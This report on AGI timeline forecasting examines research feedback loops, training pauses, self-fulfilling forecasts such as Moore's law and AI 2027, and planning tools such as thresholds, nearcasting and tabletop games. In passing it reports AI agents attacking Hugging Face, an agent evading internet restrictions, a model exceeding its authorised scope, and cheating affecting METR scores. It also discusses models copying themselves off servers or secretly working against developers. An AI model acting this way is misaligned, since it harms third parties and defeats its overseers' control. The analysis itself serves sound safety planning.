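Both estimates came out before METR's report on Anthropic. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises one of Naam's arguments from September, that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. METR's figures count against that, at least for one company. They don't refute his argument from diminishing returns, because Anthropic's computing power was also growing, so its progress could have sped up even if each step required more computing power.

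The disagreement matters because small differences in the strength of the feedback move the date by years. The next table assumes, for illustration, that AGI is 40 index points above the best model of November 2026 and takes the recent pace of 14 points a year. If staff and computing power stay fixed, a 15% threshold means each point is about 15% harder to gain than the one before. If each point also makes research 9% more productive, each takes 1.15 ÷ 1.09, or 1.055, times as long as the one before.

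| Productivity gain per point | Time for each point, compared with the last | Time for 40 points | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5.5% longer | 9.8 years | 2036 |
| 12% | 2.7% longer | 5.0 years | Late 2031 |
| 15% | The same | 2.9 years | Autumn 2029 |
| 18% | 2.5% shorter | 1.8 years | Autumn 2028 |
| 21% | 5% shorter | 1.3 years | Early 2028 |

In practice, AGI would arrive sooner than the dates in the top rows, because companies are still adding chips and researchers. But the 9% comes from engineers' own reports, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such reports can be. If the true figure is 12%, the date would be nearly five years earlier.

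This uncertainty is probably the one that better data would reduce most. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. But companies have reasons to refuse. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

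Infobae reports that researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret even the unredacted data, so full disclosure would not remove all doubt. The past speed of AI development is also an imperfect guide to its future speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI development can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate.

### Pauses, shortages and missing ideas

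Extrapolating a trend assumes that companies will keep doing roughly what they have been doing, but OpenAI stopped doing so several times in 2026. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

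A two-week pause hardly affects a date in 2030. The shelved release is a bigger problem for forecasters because the model exists but the public can't use it. A forecaster who follows only public models would record a delay even when people inside OpenAI could see progress.

Longer interruptions are harder to predict because they depend on decisions. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, according to The Indian Express, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. A forecaster might give AGI by 2030 a 50% chance if development continues and 15% if there is a long pause. With a 30% chance of such a pause, the overall figure is:

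0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 15% ≈ 40%

If the chance of a pause is only 10%, the figure is about 47%. No measurement of AI models can show which of those two percentages is right.

Shortages are easier to study because researchers can count power stations and chip factories. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on computing power. A shortage of memory chips, which AI processors need in large quantities, would also limit it. Any of these could slow both the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, which has historically depended on more computing power.

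Text is another limited resource. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of high-quality, public, human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Running out may matter less than it sounds, because developers can generate synthetic data, and some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress consists of getting more out of the same data. Whether this will be enough is still unknown.

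More data helps least if AGI needs a method that nobody has discovered. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that today's language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. Sarma and colleagues also describe a stronger version of this view, in which current systems can't invent the missing method either, so automating research wouldn't bring it sooner.

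On the other side, performance has improved predictably with scale over several orders of magnitude, and no principle determines where that should stop. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, argues that AI research resembles the kind of maths at which AI has suddenly become very good. He points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says that one has now solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward.

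Sarma and colleagues think that training runs costing $10 billion or more would be the most informative evidence. The case for a missing method would weaken if the resulting models could handle unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning, and strengthen if they improved mainly on familiar tests. But failure at that scale wouldn't show what the missing method is or when someone will find it.

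### Nobody has a track record on AGI

Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Forecasts that pass this check are called calibrated, and the check requires many forecasts with known outcomes. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet score a forecast that it will arrive by 2035, and its arrival would provide only one result. If AGI came in 2029, someone who had given it a 60% chance by 2030 would look better than someone who had given it 30%, but both had said it could happen by then.

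Forecasters can build a track record on shorter-term questions, but skill at those may not carry over to longer-term ones. Sarma and colleagues write that AI researchers know the subject but mostly haven't trained as forecasters, that superforecasters have the opposite strengths, and that there is no empirical basis for deciding which group to trust more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion.

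In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that past long-range forecasts on other subjects provide little evidence of how well people can predict events ten or more years ahead. Many were too vague to score, few included probabilities, and it was hard to tell how difficult each one had been.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran one of the better tests of long-range forecasting in 2023, when they scored judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where expertise gave no advantage. The researchers had chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Someone who predicts that a border will stay where it is will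 usually be right, even over decades. AI capabilities have recently changed a great deal every year, so specialists may not have even this limited advantage in forecasting AGI.

Experts have also disagreed widely on much narrower questions. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. If the solution Patel mentions holds up, it came about 14 years before that deadline. That would help compare the two groups' forecasts about mathematics, but it wouldn't show which group is better at predicting when AGI will arrive.

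### Can uneven abilities add up to AGI?

Some researchers think that no amount of evidence could give the date of AGI, because no single event would mark its arrival. AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged". In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work than those without it on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on a task outside them. If AI keeps improving unevenly, it will surpass people at different times on different tasks, and nobody will be able to name the year in which it became "general".

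Sarma and colleagues reply that some definitions of AGI are coherent even though AI's abilities are uneven. If AGI means doing *all* tasks as well as a human expert, it arrives when AI matches human experts on the last remaining task. But they accept that unevenness makes partial progress hard to interpret. An AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

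Their reply works less well for definitions based on *most* economically valuable work. Suppose AI can do 45% of that work in 2028, 55% in 2030 and 60% in 2036. The same progress would then put AGI around 2029 if "most" means more than half, but seven years later if it means 60%.

Unevenness also affects the research feedback. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising the benchmarks used in AI research, from the "broad" ones that most jobs require. AI could improve very quickly at narrow capabilities without a matching effect on the rest of the economy.

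Sarma and colleagues go further and suggest that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. If so, some disputes will last until someone finds a better way to think about intelligence. For now, they recommend tracking several abilities separately instead of waiting for one threshold.

### Which signals are the most reliable?

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence that people commonly use to judge how close AGI is. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each kind is, and don't measure how well it predicts a particular year.

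| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | High | AGI may need more than compute |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can create bubbles or spend too little |
| Movement of forecasts toward earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | A change in methods or tests could break the pattern |
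| Specific predicted dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a lot |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Nobody agrees on how quickly AI will spread |

Specific dates get a low rating, though a year-by-year timeline is built around one. This is compatible with the high rating for the movement of forecasts, because people can agree that AGI is closer than they used to think while disagreeing about the year. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all reached it by looking at METR's graph. Investment isn't fully independent evidence either, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, because the companies that spend the most on AI often make the boldest predictions about it.

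Uncertainty makes both earlier and later dates for AGI more plausible, though people often treat it only as a reason to expect AGI later. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 2032 and then learns that the evidence behind it is less reliable than it seemed. Unless the flaw biased the estimate in one direction, the forecaster should give more probability to both 2028 and 2060.

Forecasters have recently both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. But Naam found that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimated progress on OpenAI's real research tasks.

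## Can a published timeline change what happens?

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AGI might affect what it predicts, because the people who build, fund and regulate AI can read it and act on it. Forecasters therefore have to guess how readers will respond, which makes the date even more uncertain.

Publishing a forecast can make the predicted event more likely (a self-fulfilling forecast) or less likely (a self-defeating one). The same forecast can have both effects, because different readers respond differently.

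| Who responds | How an early date could bring AGI sooner | How it could delay AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | They expect large profits soon and pay for more chips | They pull out if the early milestones don't arrive |
| Researchers | They join the companies that seem closest | They leave, or move to safety work |
| Rival companies and states | Each fears the other will get there first, so both hurry and test less | They fear the same accident and agree on limits |
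| Governments | They approve power plants and data centres faster | They require tests before a company may train or release a model |
| Company leaders | They put more people and chips into automating research | They hold back models until safeguards improve |

Late dates can have effects too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that they may slow development by reducing investment or making people complacent. But complacent regulators might leave companies free to go faster, so it isn't obvious whether late dates slow development or speed it up.

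The effects may be smaller than they sound. If training compute grows fourfold a year and a forecast persuades investors to double a company's budget, the company could do a training run of a given size only about six months earlier (4^½ = 2), assuming it could get the chips.

These effects are also hard to demonstrate. Someone has to have read the forecast, acted differently because of it, and changed the date by doing so. It's often possible to show that an influential person read a forecast, but much harder to show the other two steps.

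A self-defeating forecast is also hard to score. If a timeline to AGI in 2030 prompts a slowdown and AGI arrives in 2033, the date was wrong, but AGI might have arrived in 2030 without the slowdown. The AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem by making its forecasts conditional on nobody slowing development down.

### How Moore's law became a plan

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted this would continue for at least another decade, which implied a roughly thousandfold increase. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, or 32-fold in a decade. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, his newer data included more microprocessors, which packed components less densely than memory chips did.

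Moore's law was an ordinary forward timeline until companies started planning around it. Gordon E. Moore told Scientific American that companies put in the effort to stay on the curve because they knew they had to in order to remain competitive. He thought the law had helped Japanese chipmakers in particular. The capacity of memory chips quadrupled with each generation, from one megabit to four, 16 and 64, and once Japanese companies had seen the pattern, they could work out the next product as well as anyone. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, also credits foreign competition with making the industry accept the law as fact.

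In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, used Moore's law as the baseline for a national technology roadmap. A later international version covered up to about 15 years ahead. Chipmakers need a shared schedule because they can't produce a new generation of chips until other companies have the right machines and materials ready. An equipment maker that trusted the roadmap could start work years before the first order. If everyone kept to the schedule, the forecast came true partly because they had believed it.

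In 1996 Gordon Moore called Moore's law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes a later remark that the law "almost drove" the industry instead of just recording its progress.

This is unusually good evidence that a forecast influenced an industry, because the roadmaps show companies planning around it and Moore described the effect himself. Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without it. But belief in a faster pace wasn't enough to produce it. Moore had to slow his own forecast in 1975, and he complained in the interview that people often quoted a doubling time of 18 months, which he had never given. The actual doubling time was still about two years.

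The meaning of Moore's law also changed over time, which made the prediction easier to fulfil. Moore wrote that people came to apply the term to almost anything in the industry that grew exponentially, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* describes repeated changes in what it referred to.

### OpenAI's two dates

AI companies have no public roadmap of this kind, but OpenAI has set dates for itself. On an October 2025 livestream, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information.

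The goal of building an automated researcher has shaped OpenAI's work. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes the goal as the company's "North Star", which brought together its research on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). But OpenAI presumably had this goal before it announced any dates, and outsiders can't tell how much difference the dates made.

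On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It uses "research intern" to mean AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

Many of the figures OpenAI published measure how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, whereas before June they had run for less time in total than people worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but they had much more computing power.

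Success rates are a closer measure of the goal. They generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention.

These figures don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because an intern works under direction and the definition doesn't specify how often it has to succeed. That omission also weakens the claim, because an outsider can't say what result would have counted as missing the goal.

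The March 2028 goal looks much harder. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning is only a tiny share of what the agents produce.

A company's target and an outsider's forecast are different kinds of evidence. OpenAI can work toward building an automated researcher by March 2028 and decide whether it has succeeded, while an independent forecaster who predicts the same date can do neither. OpenAI's date carries some information because the company can assign people and chips to the goal. But a company may also choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff, and it can define the goal loosely when the date comes.

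Someone who forecasts 2028 because OpenAI said 2028 also adds no independent evidence. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can easily make the same mistakes.

### Did AI 2027 feed a race?

AI 2027 wasn't written to sell a product, but it had many more readers than most forecasts, and some of those readers worked in government. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (Sun, 2025), Kokotajlo said congressional staffers were among the hundred or so people consulted on the scenario. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

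Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* was widely read in policy circles, according to *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, a New York Times column reprinted in The Star. None of this shows that either work changed a policy. An official who already worries about China can read AI 2027 as a reason for caution or as a reason to hurry. Others may not believe the forecast. In the same column, Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said it didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence.

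Some critics think short timelines make a race more likely. A company can tell investors that AGI is close, then tell the government that safety rules would let China get there first. Kokotajlo says this worry keeps him up at night "a bit". He expects AI companies to cite AI 2027 when they raise money and as an excuse for cutting corners on safety.

He first argues that the companies are rationalising what they already want to do, and would find another excuse if AI 2027 didn't exist. He also thinks the public needs to know where AI is heading. He compares the situation to a bus driving toward a cliff, where it would be silly to keep quiet for fear that the driver will accelerate, since the best hope is that the driver brakes.

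These two answers are in some tension. If AI 2027 has too little influence to make companies go faster, it's not clear why it would have enough to make anyone slow down. Kokotajlo could reply that people inside the companies already knew the argument, so the scenario mainly informs everyone else. That's plausible, but it only explains who should respond to the scenario and offers no evidence of how they did.

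Sun also suggests that AI 2027 could become self-fulfilling through training data, because a model trained on it might learn that AIs are supposed to take over. Kokotajlo agrees that companies should remove the scenario from their training data, but says nobody should trust a model whose behaviour depends on whether it was removed.

### Using fast progress to argue for a slowdown

Company leaders can also cite fast progress as a reason to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. Amodei's other reason was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

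He thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models show many of the relevant faults, so researchers could make good use of "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. His argument implies that a delay becomes more valuable as the danger gets closer.

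Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and governments try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let evaluators in too, while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Altman's promise is fairly good evidence that the essay had an effect. His agreement with the general idea is weaker evidence because, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said OpenAI had already been discussing it for weeks.

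At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation to slow development. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks.

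In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians of wide distributions, and the waiting periods would have to apply throughout the takeoff.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
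| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

Even the longest of these delays is well short of a year. Lifland wants a full pause and a deal with China, so he has a reason to call the measures inadequate, but a cruder calculation gives a similar answer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts improving itself rapidly. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay progress by 12 weeks in total.

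The six-week postponement gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. OpenAI's figures show how easily work can move to other models. In August, OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra, and the computing power for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

Critics of Amodei's slowdown also suspect that it is marketing. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's shares began trading 11 days before the second essay, and that nobody outside the company can check when the postponed training was originally due to start. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the news came out, but a major index was adding them that day, so the essay may not have been the cause.

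The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, where the company listed among the risks that it had postponed a training run by more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did delay the run. But Amodei says he is slowing down because of the acceleration he has seen in the industry and the attack on Hugging Face. He doesn't say that a published timeline changed his mind.

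## How can a planner use a timeline without relying on its dates?

Planners can't wait for forecasters to agree on when AGI will arrive. Military planners disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for it because it's plausible and the consequences would be severe. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way, using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for instead of optimising for a single date.

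They also want planners to name in advance the events that would make them reconsider. Their two examples are AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

AI may already be close to both triggers, depending on how planners read them. METR's November update estimated that GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 40 hours. If that figure doubles every four months, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in January 2027. But if "completing" a task means succeeding 80% of the time, and AI can do that only on tasks a fifth as long, it wouldn't reach two weeks until about October 2027. On the second trigger, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, but leading work under supervision may not count as automating it. A usable trigger therefore has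 to specify the tasks, the success rate and who does the measuring.

### From a waypoint to a prepared response

Suppose a backcast from AGI in 2030 includes this waypoint: "By the end of 2027, AI succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person 90 hours." An imaginary labour ministry wants to use this waypoint. The ministry needs 18 months to build a larger unemployment-insurance system and wants to finish before AI reaches a 2,000-hour horizon, which again stands in for AGI.

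The indicator is METR's 50% time horizon for the best public model. To set the threshold, the ministry works back from the target by the time it needs to prepare:

threshold = target horizon ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

If the horizon doubles every 122 days, it doubles about 4.5 times in eighteen months, so the threshold is 2,000 ÷ 2^4.5, or about 90 hours. When METR reports a horizon that long, the ministry starts hiring staff and building the system. It raises benefits only after unemployment among office workers has risen by, say, two percentage points.

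Sarma and colleagues think different policies should be based on different evidence, which supports splitting the response in two. Security measures should depend on what AI can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but governments have to build the means of delivering it beforehand.

The ministry starts when the horizon reaches 90 hours, whether that happens in early 2027 or in 2029. The year in the waypoint no longer matters, but the pace of growth still does.

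| Horizon doubles every | Threshold for an 18-month project | When AI reaches it, starting from 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 28 hours | Already passed |
| 122 days | 90 hours | January 2027 |
| 244 days | 420 hours | December 2028 |

If the ministry chooses 90 hours and growth is slow, the system will be ready about a year and a half early. If growth is as fast as in the top row, the system will be about five months late. The ministry can compare the consequences of those two mistakes without settling on a date for AGI.

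It also has to choose a scoring rule in advance. METR's values for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating, so the same test could have put Sol well below the threshold or far above it.

Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People also find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and they argue about what it means once AI crosses it. But if officials are free to reinterpret every threshold, they can also ignore them all. A reasonable compromise is to require a decision at the threshold without fixing in advance what it will be. At 90 hours, the minister would have 30 days to start the project or publish the reasons for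 not doing so.

### Assuming that AGI is close

Some people assume an early date to see what they would lack if it were right. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky gave the name "nearcasting" to one version of this approach, which is to ask what people should do if transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. The name comes from election "nowcasts", which estimate who would win if people voted today.

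Karnofsky imagines a company called Magma that has good reason to think that within about a year it can build AI that automates science. Its researchers train models by rewarding behaviour that people approve of, and still know little about what happens inside the models. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months without a less careful rival overtaking it. Karnofsky then asks how Magma should use that time.

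A nearcast skips the yearly steps of a backcast by moving the end point to the present. That makes the scenario easier to picture, but Karnofsky accepts that it implies a more sudden change than he expects. He defends the method partly because, if AGI comes early, it will arrive in a world like the present one and leave little time to react. People can also repeat the exercise as the world changes and see whether they still recommend the same actions. An action they still recommend after several rounds probably doesn't depend much on the date.

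In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, poses a stricter version of the problem. He imagines an AI company announcing that it will build AGI by 2027 and carry out whatever plan he gives it, but won't accept a delay of more than three months.

Hobbhahn began with a year-by-year timeline in which AI reliably handles eight-hour machine-learning tasks in 2026, replaces a top researcher in 2027, and by 2029 can automate more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024. These were his median dates, but he thinks anyone who gives such a timeline more than a 10% chance should want a plan for it.

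He then asked what the company must have in place by 2027 at a minimum. It has to keep anyone from stealing the model, and keep the model from copying itself off the company's servers. It also has to be sure that the first AI to speed up safety research substantially isn't secretly working against its developers, or at least that it couldn't succeed if it were.

Planning around a deadline helped Hobbhahn find problems that a list of good ideas could have hidden. He wanted companies to keep models' written reasoning readable, even if ordinary uses then cost twice as much and the riskiest ones five times as much. But he noted that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not pay for that either. He also found no public plan detailed enough for the stakes, and asked AI companies to publish theirs so that outsiders could criticise them.

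A reader on the Alignment Forum pointed out a further assumption, that governments would not intervene. A plan that relied on the American government to supervise AI companies and curb the race between them would look very different. So assuming a date can reveal gaps in a plan, but which gaps people find also depends on who they assume will act.

### What people do in tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, a group makes decisions within the assumed future. By October 2025, according to Girven, RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions of its "Day After AGI" exercises, using nine crises. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds. Participants typically play senior officials who have to advise the president on how to respond.

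*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions built on a scenario in which China begins a $200 billion project to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims that it has already built AGI and asks the government for help. Participants had to judge whether either claim was technically credible, and wanted the government to be able to check. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Officials who appear to disagree about how to respond to China may therefore disagree about what China is trying to build. Participants who expected a lasting advantage for whoever reached AGI first wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

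In a second crisis scenario, rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. They concluded that, before such an attack, the government needs a way to identify the attacker quickly, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face nine months after the report came out.

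A third crisis involves the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) found that 119 participants across ten sessions gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

That result is less informative than it sounds, because people who have just finished a two-hour pandemic exercise will ask for earlier warning of pandemics. The exercises show what officials would lack in a given crisis, but the organisers choose the crisis. To decide whether to fund disease surveillance or the identification of cyberattackers, a planner still needs to know how likely each crisis is.

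Congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have played the AI Futures Project's longer exercise, which helped shape AI 2027. The AI Futures Project says that cyberattacks happen in every game and that most games end with superintelligence. Every game starts after an American company has automated its coding and China has stolen the model, so these results aren't probabilities of what will happen.

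The games are better at producing ideas. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo describes a game in which players used advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors. The American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, so a treaty that had looked unenforceable became possible. But the president also used the detectors to test his own staff for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says his team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors before that game. A government planning for an AI treaty can now ask whether AI could build a reliable one, which nobody knows.

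### Attaching questions to a story

Exercises and scenarios don't show a planner which future is becoming more likely. Forecasting questions can, but forecasters can only score narrow ones. "Will AI transform the economy?" matters a great deal but is too vague to settle, so forecasters have to ask questions like "Will METR report a horizon above 90 hours by the end of 2027?", which is easy to settle but doesn't matter much on its own.

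In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021, first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020), Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasts. Planners write several scenarios, then attach a cluster of short-term questions to each. Together, the answers can show which scenario the world is moving toward, though no single answer is enough. Their reason for combining the two, quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), is that scenarios are often too broad to be useful and forecasts too narrow.

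Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simpler version on its forecasting site, Foretell. CSET's *Future Indices* describes how researchers took a large question, such as tension between the United States and China, chose measurable quantities that bear on it, and combined forecasts of those quantities.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. For two pathways, one with AGI in 2030 and one with AGI in 2040:

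new odds = old odds × (chance of the answer if 2030 ÷ chance of the answer if 2040)

Suppose a planner considers only these two pathways, gives the earlier one a 40% chance, and wants to know whether METR's horizon will pass 90 hours by the end of 2027. If the horizon grew steadily from 40 hours in September 2026 to 2,000 hours by the end of 2030, it would be about 130 hours at the end of 2027. If it took until the end of 2040 to reach 2,000 hours, again growing steadily, it would be below 60 hours at the end of 2027.

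The planner gives "yes" a 90% chance on the 2030 pathway. On the 2040 pathway, the planner still gives it as much as 50%, because AI could get very good at software tasks long before AGI.

- If the horizon passes 90 hours, the odds become (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 1.2, and the chance of the 2030 pathway rises from 40% to 55%.
- If it doesn't, the odds become (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.13, and the chance falls to 12%.

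Passing the waypoint changes the planner's probability estimate by 15 percentage points, and missing it changes the estimate by 28. A cluster can include questions for which a "yes" is more informative. The numbers in this table are also invented.

| By the end of 2027 | Chance if 2030 | Chance if 2040 | "Yes" multiplies the odds by | "No" multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon passes 90 hours | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
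| AI leads over half the research at a top AI company | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| AI completes most week-long office projects outside software in an independent test | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |

If the answers are yes, yes and no, the odds of the 2030 pathway become 0.67 × 1.8 × 3 × 0.67 = 2.4, which is a probability of 71%.

That calculation assumes that the answers are independent once we know the pathway, and they probably aren't. An AI with a long time horizon is more likely to lead research on either pathway, so the second "yes" partly repeats the evidence from the first. If the second "yes" counts for a factor of 1.5 instead of 3, the result falls from 71% to 55%. The percentages in the middle columns are also judgements, and two planners who disagree about them will draw different conclusions from the same event. But planners have to write these percentages down before the event, which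 makes it harder to claim afterwards that they expected the result all along.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A planner also wants to know what a policy would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20% forecast of some event is little help here, because it doesn't show whether any action would change that probability. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as the chance of AGI by 2030 if Congress passes a licensing law and the chance if it doesn't.

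Such forecasts are easy to misread. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly, and Congress is much more likely to act if AI advances fast.

| | Chance that the law passes | AGI by 2030 with the law | AGI by 2030 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances fast | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| AI advances slowly | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The law makes AGI by 2030 less likely in both rows. But a forecaster who is asked only about the law should give AGI by 2030 a 41% chance if it passes and 20% if it doesn't, because its passage is a sign that AI is advancing fast. A legislator who compared those two numbers would wrongly conclude that the law speeds AI up.

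One remedy is to specify the state of AI in the question: "If METR's time horizon is between 90 and 150 hours when Congress votes, what is the chance of AGI by 2030 with the law, and without it?" This removes much of the distortion, though Congress may still know things the forecaster doesn't.

### One detailed story or a set of them?

AI 2027 follows one course of events until its final branch. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote a set of scenarios instead. Its team began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. Each of the nine was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make the whole AI research process at least three times faster, or whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of China's.

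Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. It drafted each scenario year by year, then revised them using comments from 20 experts. Some scenarios share their early years until an event separates them. The outcomes include AI progress stalling, countries negotiating after a serious incident, and AI research taking off.

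A planner can test a policy against the whole set of futures to see how its usefulness varies between them, which a single story can't show. The ministry's insurance system would help in several of these futures and go unused in the ones where progress stalls.

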